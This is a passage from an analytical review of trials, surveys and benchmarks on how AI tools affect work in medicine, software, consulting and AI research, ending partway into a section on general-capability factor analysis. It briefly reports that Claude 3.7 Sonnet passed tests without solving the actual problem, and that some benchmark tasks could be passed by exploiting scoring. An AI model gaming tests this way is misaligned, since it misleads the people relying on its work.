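The trial closest to ordinary medical practice took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about half of 103 clinical officers to work with a tool called AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. As an officer filled in the patient's record, GPT-4o read it and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer could follow or ignore the advice.

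The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, for example when a patient came back with unresolved symptoms or needed emergency care. The analysis covered 9,347 of the 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

Those raw rates are misleading because the two groups of officers saw different shares of their patients at each clinic. One clinic supplied 585 control patients and 90 AI patients, and another supplied 24 and 329. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

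The trial found no significant benefit and makes a large one unlikely, but it couldn't have detected a modest one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Five fewer failures per 1,000 patients would be a reduction of about a quarter, which would be well worth having from a tool that cost four US cents per patient to run.

Other measures improved clearly. Expert doctors reviewed the records of 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher in the AI group. The odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. However, officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than in the care patients received. An earlier study by the clinics' operator and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), tested a nearly identical tool in the same clinics and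 found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

Errors can fall while the rate of treatment failure stays the same. About 98% of patients in the control group had no treatment failure, so many errors presumably do no visible harm within two weeks. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the choice researchers face between measuring something close to the model's effect, such as the quality of the notes, and something that matters more to patients, such as deaths, which many other things also affect.

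As in the British experiment, good advice from the model did not always reach the patient. The expert panel examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions were not clinically justified.

The University of Birmingham, which helped run the Kenyan trial, describes it in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* as one of the first randomised trials of whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. Before it, there was little evidence from routine care. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026) reviewed evaluations published from 2011 through 2025 because the effects on clinical decisions and patients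 were still uncertain.

Results were more favourable in a trial of 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese hospitals, which Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. Before seeing a specialist, some patients used a chatbot, built on a small OpenAI model, that took their history and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with the chatbot and 4.41 minutes without it, a reduction of 28.7%. Patients who used it rated communication with the doctor at 3.99 out of 5, against 3.44 for those who didn't.

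The chatbot saved specialists about 1.1 minutes per patient, even after counting the 15 seconds or so they spent reading each report. Patients spent 3.5 minutes talking to the chatbot, so their total time was about 6.7 minutes instead of 4.4, though they had typically been waiting half an hour anyway. Specialists rated the chatbot's reports far more useful than the control reports (3.69 against 1.73), which isn't surprising, since a control report contained only the patient's age and sex.

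Tao and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone got better. In their study in China, the chatbot interviewed patients and gave its findings to a specialist, so patients didn't have to know which symptoms mattered or which suggestion to believe. This is a plausible explanation for the contrast with the British experiment, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each answered 16 questions with a model's support. The researchers didn't tell them that the model's answer or its citations were wrong on some questions. The model's help made the physicians more accurate, but it also led them to trust the model when it was wrong. The net effect in a clinic depends on how often the model errs. It was right on 86.4% of the questions eligible for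 the experiment.

### Software developers

METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers is probably the most quoted study of people working with AI. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

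In a METR study, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Experts METR asked for forecasts had also expected a large speedup.

The result surprised people, but it fits METR's later study of model-written code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many tests without solving the reported problem, and a developer using it would have had to notice this and fix the code. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, so they had little to learn from a model.

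In August 2025, METR started a second experiment using the latest tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports data from more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

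A negative number means tasks took less time. Both of the newer estimates point to a speedup, though both intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the real speedup is probably larger, because so many developers now refuse to work without AI. Some would not join the study, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI.

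Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours with or without AI, and the other two take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Doing all ten takes 20 hours with AI and 56 without, a saving of 64%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the experiment, the experiment will show no saving.

METR lists other problems. It cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when AI was forbidden, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who start an agent and then work on something else while it runs can't easily say how long the first task took. The quality of the finished code sometimes differed between the two conditions, so the times weren't always for equivalent work.

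The 19% slowdown therefore applies only to a particular group using particular tools, and its confidence interval starts just above zero. It doesn't show how current agents affect developers' speed, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding them up more by early 2026. The second finding, that people misjudged their own speed, has held up better. METR still warns that developers' estimates of their own speedup can be quite unreliable, and several surveys rely on such estimates from workers.

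### Consultants and the jagged frontier

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and had the rest work without it. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), the working paper appeared in September 2023, when there was almost no rigorous field evidence on AI in professional work, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026.

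On 18 realistic tasks that suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. On another task, consultants without AI were right 84% of the time and those with AI 60% to 70% of the time, so the error rate roughly doubled with AI. The researchers described the boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it hurts as jagged, because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. Users can't see the boundary, and may trust the model just as much on tasks where it makes their work worse.

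The experiment doesn't measure how much consulting work lies beyond the frontier. In *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* (One Useful Thing), Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, explains that BCG chose the last task so that GPT-4 would give a convincing wrong answer, and that such a task was hard to find. That difficulty is evidence in the model's favour. Current models might well solve the BCG problem, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest, but the idea of a boundary that users can't see isn't specific to GPT-4.

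*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), a later field experiment by some of the same researchers, had 776 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it. This supports the favourable half of the BCG result in a different company and on different work. The experiment doesn't replicate the other half, because it had no task chosen to mislead the model. The dermatology experiment, which included wrong answers, comes closer to doing so.

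### What workers and companies report

Surveys cover far more people than trials do, and most respondents say AI helps them. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consulting firm McKinsey in May and June. Of those who use AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its impact significant.

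The 37% is a share of respondents, though people often quote it as a share of companies. Respondents gave their impression of what AI contributed, which few accounting systems record. With a sample of this size, a change of two or three points between years could be chance. McKinsey's own figures are a reason not to rely too heavily on such impressions. The share of respondents who predicted in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce was about double the share who now report that it did.

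*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. If AI helps scientists come up with hypotheses faster but doesn't speed up experiments, they can save hours every week without publishing more results.

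The Los Angeles Times' *AI is cutting hours of office work* (2026) reports a survey of 6,000 workers in the US, UK and Australia, who said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week but that they spent over six hours checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already allow for that, the net saving is under five hours. Workers also said that more than a third of their AI sessions failed and needed a restart or substantial rework. Although 75% of workers reported higher productivity, only 13% of organisations saw significant business gains. The survey's publisher is an institute sponsored by Glean, an AI company that sells tools for finding the documents an AI system needs, so Glean benefits if people see checking and rework as a problem.

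None of these figures measures capability very well. A worker who reports saving seven hours is comparing the week with an imagined week without AI, and METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Workers can also underestimate the benefit by forgetting tasks they would never have attempted without AI.

Profit is an even less direct measure of what a model can do. If a hundred accountants each save four hours a week, and their employer keeps all hundred and wins no new clients, profit doesn't rise. If every accounting firm saves the same four hours, competition may push them to pass the gain on to clients as lower fees. A mediocre chatbot could raise profit by making it harder for customers to reach a person. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents also said that operating costs had limited their use of AI. A flat 37% is good evidence that companies are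 slow to turn AI into money, but it is compatible with models that are improving quickly or not at all.

### What a trial measures and a benchmark doesn't

A simple formula separates the model's contribution from the user's. Let $m$ be the chance that the model is right. Let $a$ be the chance that the user ends up right when the model is right, and $c$ the chance that the user ends up right when the model is wrong. Then the chance that the two together get the right answer is

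$$T = m\,a + (1-m)\,c.$$

A benchmark estimates, at best, the model's accuracy $m$, while a trial measures $T$, the accuracy of people using the model. On the BCG problem that GPT-4 was meant to fail, $m$ was close to zero, so $c$, the share of users who are right when the model is wrong, was between 60% and 70%, well below the 84% that consultants managed on their own. If $c$ is 65% and consultants are right 95% of the time when the model is right, they need a model that is right about 63% of the time to match that 84%. If they stopped checking its answers and $c$ fell to 30%, they would need one that is right about 83% of the time. A better model can therefore make its users less accurate if their trust in it grows too much relative to its improvement, and no examination score would reveal this.

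In the British experiment, the model alone did better than people using it. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same pattern, one of radiologists reading chest X-rays and one of physicians making diagnoses. The British result is not enough to conclude that people should leave the task to the model, because the model scored 94.9% on scenarios that doctors had written out in full. A sick person at home has no such document, and getting the relevant facts out of that person is part of the job.

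Model-only scores can help explain the results of trials with people. The chatbots' score of 94.9% on their own makes clear that the fault in the British results lies in the conversation. Without that score, a reader might have concluded that the chatbots didn't know enough medicine and needed more medical training. The most informative trials therefore test the model alone, people alone and people with the model. METR's developer trials and the Kenyan trial had no model-only group, so their results can't separate poor advice from good advice that people used badly, except where the Kenyan panel rated the advice itself.

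Model-only tests are also much faster. A developer can run a benchmark on the day a model comes out. Bean and colleagues finished collecting data in October 2024 but published in February 2026, and the Kenyan results took almost a year to appear. By the time each study was published, newer models had long since overtaken the ones it covered.

Finally, a trial of people working with a model can't predict how well the model will do alone. Most consultants who had GPT-4's help on the BCG problem still reached the right answer, because they rejected the model's. GPT-4 working alone would have given the client the wrong answer.

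## Success on work delegated inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google delegate much of their own research and programming to agents, and both have published figures on how often the agents succeed, sorted by how long a person would need to do each task. METR, the nonprofit behind the developer trials, measures tasks the same way in a benchmark, so its results can be compared directly with results on the kind of work the benchmark should predict. The length of task agents can complete differs between the two by a factor of roughly 10 to 40, depending mostly on how reliable the agent has to be.

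### How METR measures a time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and works it out in four steps:

1. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, or estimates the time where it has no recording.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks, and a program marks each attempt.
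3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon. METR also reads off the 80% point.

The curve is logistic, which means that it has the same S shape as the formula for spotting faulty exam questions:

$$P(\text{success at length } t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 80% point lies at $h \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$, so the two points are far apart when $\beta$ is small. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. The 50% figure was a record, but the 80% figure was about the same as for older models.

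In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that its task lengths are how long the tasks take someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A five-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent works for five hours, or that it can do whatever a person can do in five hours.

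The early estimates depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 in the range that decided how the best models of 2025 scored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and on none of the two-to-four-hour tasks. The fitted curve could not match both results and put the horizon at 59 minutes. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also fixed or removed some tasks that were confusing or that an agent could pass by exploiting the scoring.

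In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work supports the second objection: a program scores every task, the agent never has to work with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

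The complaint about the human times matters more for the length of the horizons than for the trend. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The complaint about realism is harder to answer because agents may be improving faster on tidy tasks than on untidy ones.

### From one hour to 27

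Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon in March 2025, at about an hour. Opus 4.5 reached almost five hours late that year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because a model that succeeds on most of the tasks has few failures from which to estimate its limit.

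METR therefore built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with about seven in METR's 2025 paper. The rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours 20 months later is 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. The recent pace is thus somewhat faster than the average over that period, though the change of tasks makes the endpoints hard to compare exactly.

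Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

METR has begun to test models on work that software cannot grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The article points to the limits of training on checkable answers. These limits also apply to work whose success is slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction.

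A score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how many human researchers' ideas the same staff would have found useful. METR also saw improvement on the hard-to-score tasks, which headlines about models that "lag" on judgment left out. The results support the training explanation's prediction that models perform better on checkable work than on work that needs judgment. That explanation also predicts faster progress on checkable work, but the 3.6-month figure covers only checkable tasks, so it can't show whether progress on other tasks is slower. Epoch AI offers some indirect support for a difference in pace, since the three measures on which it found progress speeding up come mostly from programming and mathematics. It warns that the speed-up may be less general than those measures suggest.

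### What OpenAI and Google recorded

OpenAI's researchers use coding agents all day on real work, so the tasks aren't designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, describes how the company counts success. An AI classifier reviews the researchers' sessions and decides whether the agent did what the researcher wanted. OpenAI keeps only tasks whose outcome it can establish. It estimates how long a person would have taken to measure a task's difficulty, whereas METR times people doing the tasks it gives to AI.

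In the six months before September, a person intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. An update of 18 November, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, gives the rates at which agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October, these rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

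The rates vary far more between kinds of work. The table adds figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the update, and from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some rows are broad groups that may include narrower groups listed in other rows.

| Kind of work | Estimated success |
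|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

The order doesn't fit very well with the idea that agents do better when answers are easy to check. Agents do worst on serving code, even though a program can test whether it works and how fast it runs. They do better on technical questions, where a good answer is harder to check. Missing context may explain the order better, because serving code has to work inside a large private system. However, the table doesn't control for task length, so agents may do well on monitoring partly because each task is short.

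In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This can be consistent with the 35% success rate on tasks of less than one day, because that rate covers unaided work and an intern gets help. A researcher who corrects an agent once during a six-hour task may still save most of that time.

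Google DeepMind has published less. The technology writer Ramez Naam reports that it released a similar chart, covering a single period, with its Gemini Argon model. On that chart, agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes.

### Thirty-three times too long, or twelve

Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. He estimates the 80% horizon METR would be expected to find for a model from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models METR has tested, a gain of about five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. Naam then compares the estimate with the length of task on which the company's own agents succeed 80% of the time, which is about 16 minutes at OpenAI. That figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible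 tasks and faulty tools.

The converted benchmark horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, which works out to about nine hours for OpenAI's models and about six for Google's. These are predictions of what METR would measure, and they require extrapolating the rule a little beyond the longest measured 80% horizon Naam cites, which is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

METR also reports the 80% success threshold that Naam uses, and it is a sensible standard for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it closely. But METR's best-known figures are for 50%. The two October rates allow a rough version of the same comparison at OpenAI.

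1. On a scale where each step is a doubling, the middle of the two-to-four-hour band is 2.8 hours and the middle of the four-to-eight-hour band is 5.7 hours.
2. Fitting METR's curve through 46% at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours gives $\beta \approx 0.46$ and a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours.
3. METR's best public result is 27 hours, and $27 / 2.2 \approx 12$.

| Success rate | Company | Benchmark horizon | Company's own tasks | Ratio |
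|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Google | About 6 hours | 9 minutes | 41 |
| 80% | OpenAI | About 9 hours | 16 minutes | 33 |
| 50% | OpenAI | Up to 27 hours | About 2.2 hours | About 12 |

The ratio shrinks because the curve for real work is shallower. Even short real tasks fail fairly often for reasons unrelated to length, such as an incomprehensible request or a tool outage. These failures pull the 80% point down to minutes but move the 50% point much less.

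Naam also argues that the gap is growing, and here too the success rate matters. The same fit to OpenAI's March rates gives this:

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Length at 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The real horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, not far behind METR's 3.6 months, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. METR's pace would multiply a horizon by nearly four over seven months, so the gap between METR's horizon and the real one grew by about half at 50% success and threefold at 80%.

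The 80% row is fragile because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. Changing March's 13% to 14% would cut that month's length from 13 minutes to 9. Naam's estimate of 16 minutes is firmer because he had OpenAI's figures for more task lengths, and the near match with it is partly luck. Slow growth at 80% has also ended abruptly before. Opus 4.5's 27 minutes was no better than earlier models' results, but Mythos Preview reached four hours within months.

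### Reasons to adjust the ratio

METR's and OpenAI's human times may come from different kinds of people. METR uses the time of a skilled newcomer, and it estimates, in a passage Naam quotes, that a specialist in the field could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the system, a task it rates at three hours could take a newcomer a day or more. If the insider is three times faster than the newcomer, the ratio at 50% falls from 12 to 4. If the insider is ten times faster, it falls to about 1.2 and the gap nearly disappears, though OpenAI's ratio at 80% would still be above 3.

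Nobody has measured that factor on OpenAI's tasks, and ten is the top of METR's range. In METR's early trial, experienced developers working on projects they knew well were slower with AI, which at least suggests that familiarity gives people an advantage that a newcomer's time leaves out. OpenAI could test this fairly easily by timing a few outside contractors on a sample of the delegated tasks.

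Ambiguous requests shorten the 80% horizon proportionally more than the 50% horizon. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent that solves half of the possible ones has a measured success rate of 45%. Correcting OpenAI's October rates on that assumption raises the 50% horizon from 2.2 to 3.0 hours, lowers the ratio from 12 to 9, and raises the 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% at any length. This is why Naam has to adjust his figure, and why it is sensitive to the adjustment. METR's tasks have less of this problem because METR repairs or drops the confusing ones.

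Vague requests are part of most jobs, which is a reason to count AI failures on them. But then the human comparison should include the same requests, and people would fail some of them too.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and their choices change as the agents improve. OpenAI warns that this may account for part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If a team gives agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and serving-code tasks, with success rates of 79% and 25%, its overall rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to four tasks in five, the overall rate rises to 68% even though the agents are no better. OpenAI's September figures suggest this is a real concern, since technical help and monitoring, which both have high success rates, were among the uses that grew most between January and August. Sorting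 tasks by length doesn't remove the effect, because each length band contains several kinds of work.

The mix of delegated tasks may also have become harder. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports on the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who made at least one request worth more than eight hours of an experienced person's time rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. People who trust an agent more will give it tasks they would once have done themselves, and many researchers now run four or more agents at once, so a speculative attempt takes little of their attention. If the mix did become harder, the success rate understates the improvement. The cleanest fix would be to give old and new models the same fixed sample of delegated tasks.

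The success counts may be unreliable. OpenAI, which sells coding agents, used its own classifier to decide what counted as success. Excluding uncertain outcomes probably inflates the success rates, because open-ended work often has uncertain outcomes and METR found that models do worse on it. Some researchers told OpenAI that apparently finished work contained mistakes that took a lot of work to correct, and a classifier may miss these. However, OpenAI published rates as low as 25%, which its critics now use. Google's figure has had less scrutiny because it comes from one chart.

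OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on estimates of human time. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help on one of the company's main internal channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those requests have moved. One team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. If agents failed on all but the shortest tasks as often as the 80% comparison suggests, they probably would not have replaced this help. But troubleshooting is one of the things agents do best, so the decline in requests is weak evidence about the other tasks in the table.

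### Faster progress at Anthropic

Naam's figures suggest that agents are still far from doing research alone. METR's other November report covers whether they speed it up. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had access to internal data at Anthropic, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the findings at length. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges that the company is improving its models "on well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

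METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that share as about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty.

This is real evidence against reading Naam's ratio as a measure of usefulness. An agent that fails on its own at half of all three-hour tasks can still double a team's speed if people steer it, and staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, in informal polls that METR treats as very weak evidence. Even if they were right, a company wouldn't move 12 times as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times faster and left the other half alone, the whole would go

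$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

times faster, which is close to what METR found.

However, this evidence is partly circular, because METR measures research progress by the models' benchmark scores, and it is unclear how much those scores mean outside the benchmark. METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, and gives the index's focus on verifiable tasks as one possible reason. It also notes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

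Others read the same trend differently. Naam points out that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals for part of the period, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, replots METR's chart and finds that a single jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fits the data quite well. According to the Russian account, OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index shows a much smaller change. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 that Epoch estimates for the field since late 2024. At five points per doubling, 16.4 points a year would double a horizon every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's pace.

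Outsiders can't settle the matter from what METR published, because Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make them harder to check, but argued that the missing details would show other developers how to go faster.

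## Statistical tests for a single general capability

METR measured the pace of Anthropic's progress with an index that gives each model one number. That number is a fair summary only if a model's scores on different tests mostly rise and fall together. Researchers who analyze the scores find that they do move together, but disagree about why.

### Factor analysis on a table of scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. Factor analysis, which grew out of that work, looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores are correlated.

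For AI, the data is a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales every column to have an average of 0 and the same spread, then assumes that each model's scores follow

$$z_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{jk} f_k + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark $j$. The factors $f_1$ to $f_k$ are the hidden quantities, and each model has its own amount of each. The loading $\lambda_{jm}$ is how strongly benchmark $j$ depends on factor $m$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is anything peculiar to that benchmark, such as an odd answer format. A program finds the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between the columns. If one factor accounts for much of the variation across many tests, researchers call it a *general factor*.

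A general factor is largely a restatement of the average correlation. If every pair of $p$ benchmarks has the same correlation $r$, the strongest dimension accounts for a share of

$$\frac{1 + (p-1)\,r}{p}$$

of all the variation. Twelve benchmarks that all correlate at 0.79 give 81%. For human mental tests the usual share is 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

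Krakauer also separates the statistical pattern from the claim that a single capacity causes it. Only the pattern is well established, for people as well as for models. A factor analysis of every phone sold since 2010 would produce a strong factor of general phone quality, because phones with better cameras also have better screens and batteries. The factor would separate old phones from new ones very well, but no part of a phone would correspond to it. Among this year's phones, a better camera might even mean shorter battery life.

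The word "general" can mean that scores on different tests rise together or that a model can do most things. Factor analysis tests only for the first. A set of models that are bad at everything can have a strong general factor, as long as some are consistently less bad than others.

### Model size as a common cause

Two early studies, both reviewed by Kearns, found general factors that partly reflected model size. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models and found three factors. The largest correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac narrowed 3,862 open models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones. They tried to group the tests into categories from research on human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but that grouping didn't fit the data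 acceptably. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation.

Kearns tested whether a general capability factor simply reflects model size, using the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks included spotting sarcasm and following objects as people swap them. A plain factor analysis found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tests had in common. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

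To adjust for size, Kearns fitted a curve predicting each puzzle score from the number of parameters and kept only the part of the score it didn't predict. The strongest dimension's share of the variation fell from about 62% to 49%, and the average correlation between puzzle sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48. A model that is good for its size at one kind of puzzle therefore still tends to be good for its size at the others.

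The comparisons in the thesis don't support its conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. The dominant factor did disappear in the model that Kearns proposes, where the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. But that model differs from the plain one both by including size and by stretching the scores, so that a gain near the top of the scale counts for more than the same gain in the middle. A version with the stretching but without size split the variation almost identically, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the stretching removed the dominant factor and adding size made almost no difference.

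Kearns also tried to predict each puzzle set from the other 18. The proposed model had a lower average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference was far from statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from one puzzle set.

### Release date as a common cause

AI companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so later studies adjust for release date instead. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which by itself would make all the scores correlate.

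Krakauer had complete scores for only 19 models on five benchmarks. One dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in those scores, or 77% after removing the time trend. Krakauer argues that this general factor has been breaking up since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, when its share fell from a peak of 92% to 64%. The 64% figure comes from four models on four benchmarks, so a single unusual model could have produced it.

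Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that the correlations between the five benchmarks mostly turn negative once the general factor is removed, averaging −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce this average, because the benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor. Each model's leftover scores must therefore add up to roughly zero, so a positive one forces others to be negative. With five benchmarks of similar spread, the average correlation has to be close to $-1/(5-1) = -0.25$, whatever the models can do.

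*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a much larger table, taken from a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard saved on 6 July 2026. It covers 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid work or multi-step tool use. These are GDPval (office work products), Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests of customer service agents, τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking. Few configurations have scores on all four, so the main tests use the 96 that have scores on all twelve benchmarks.

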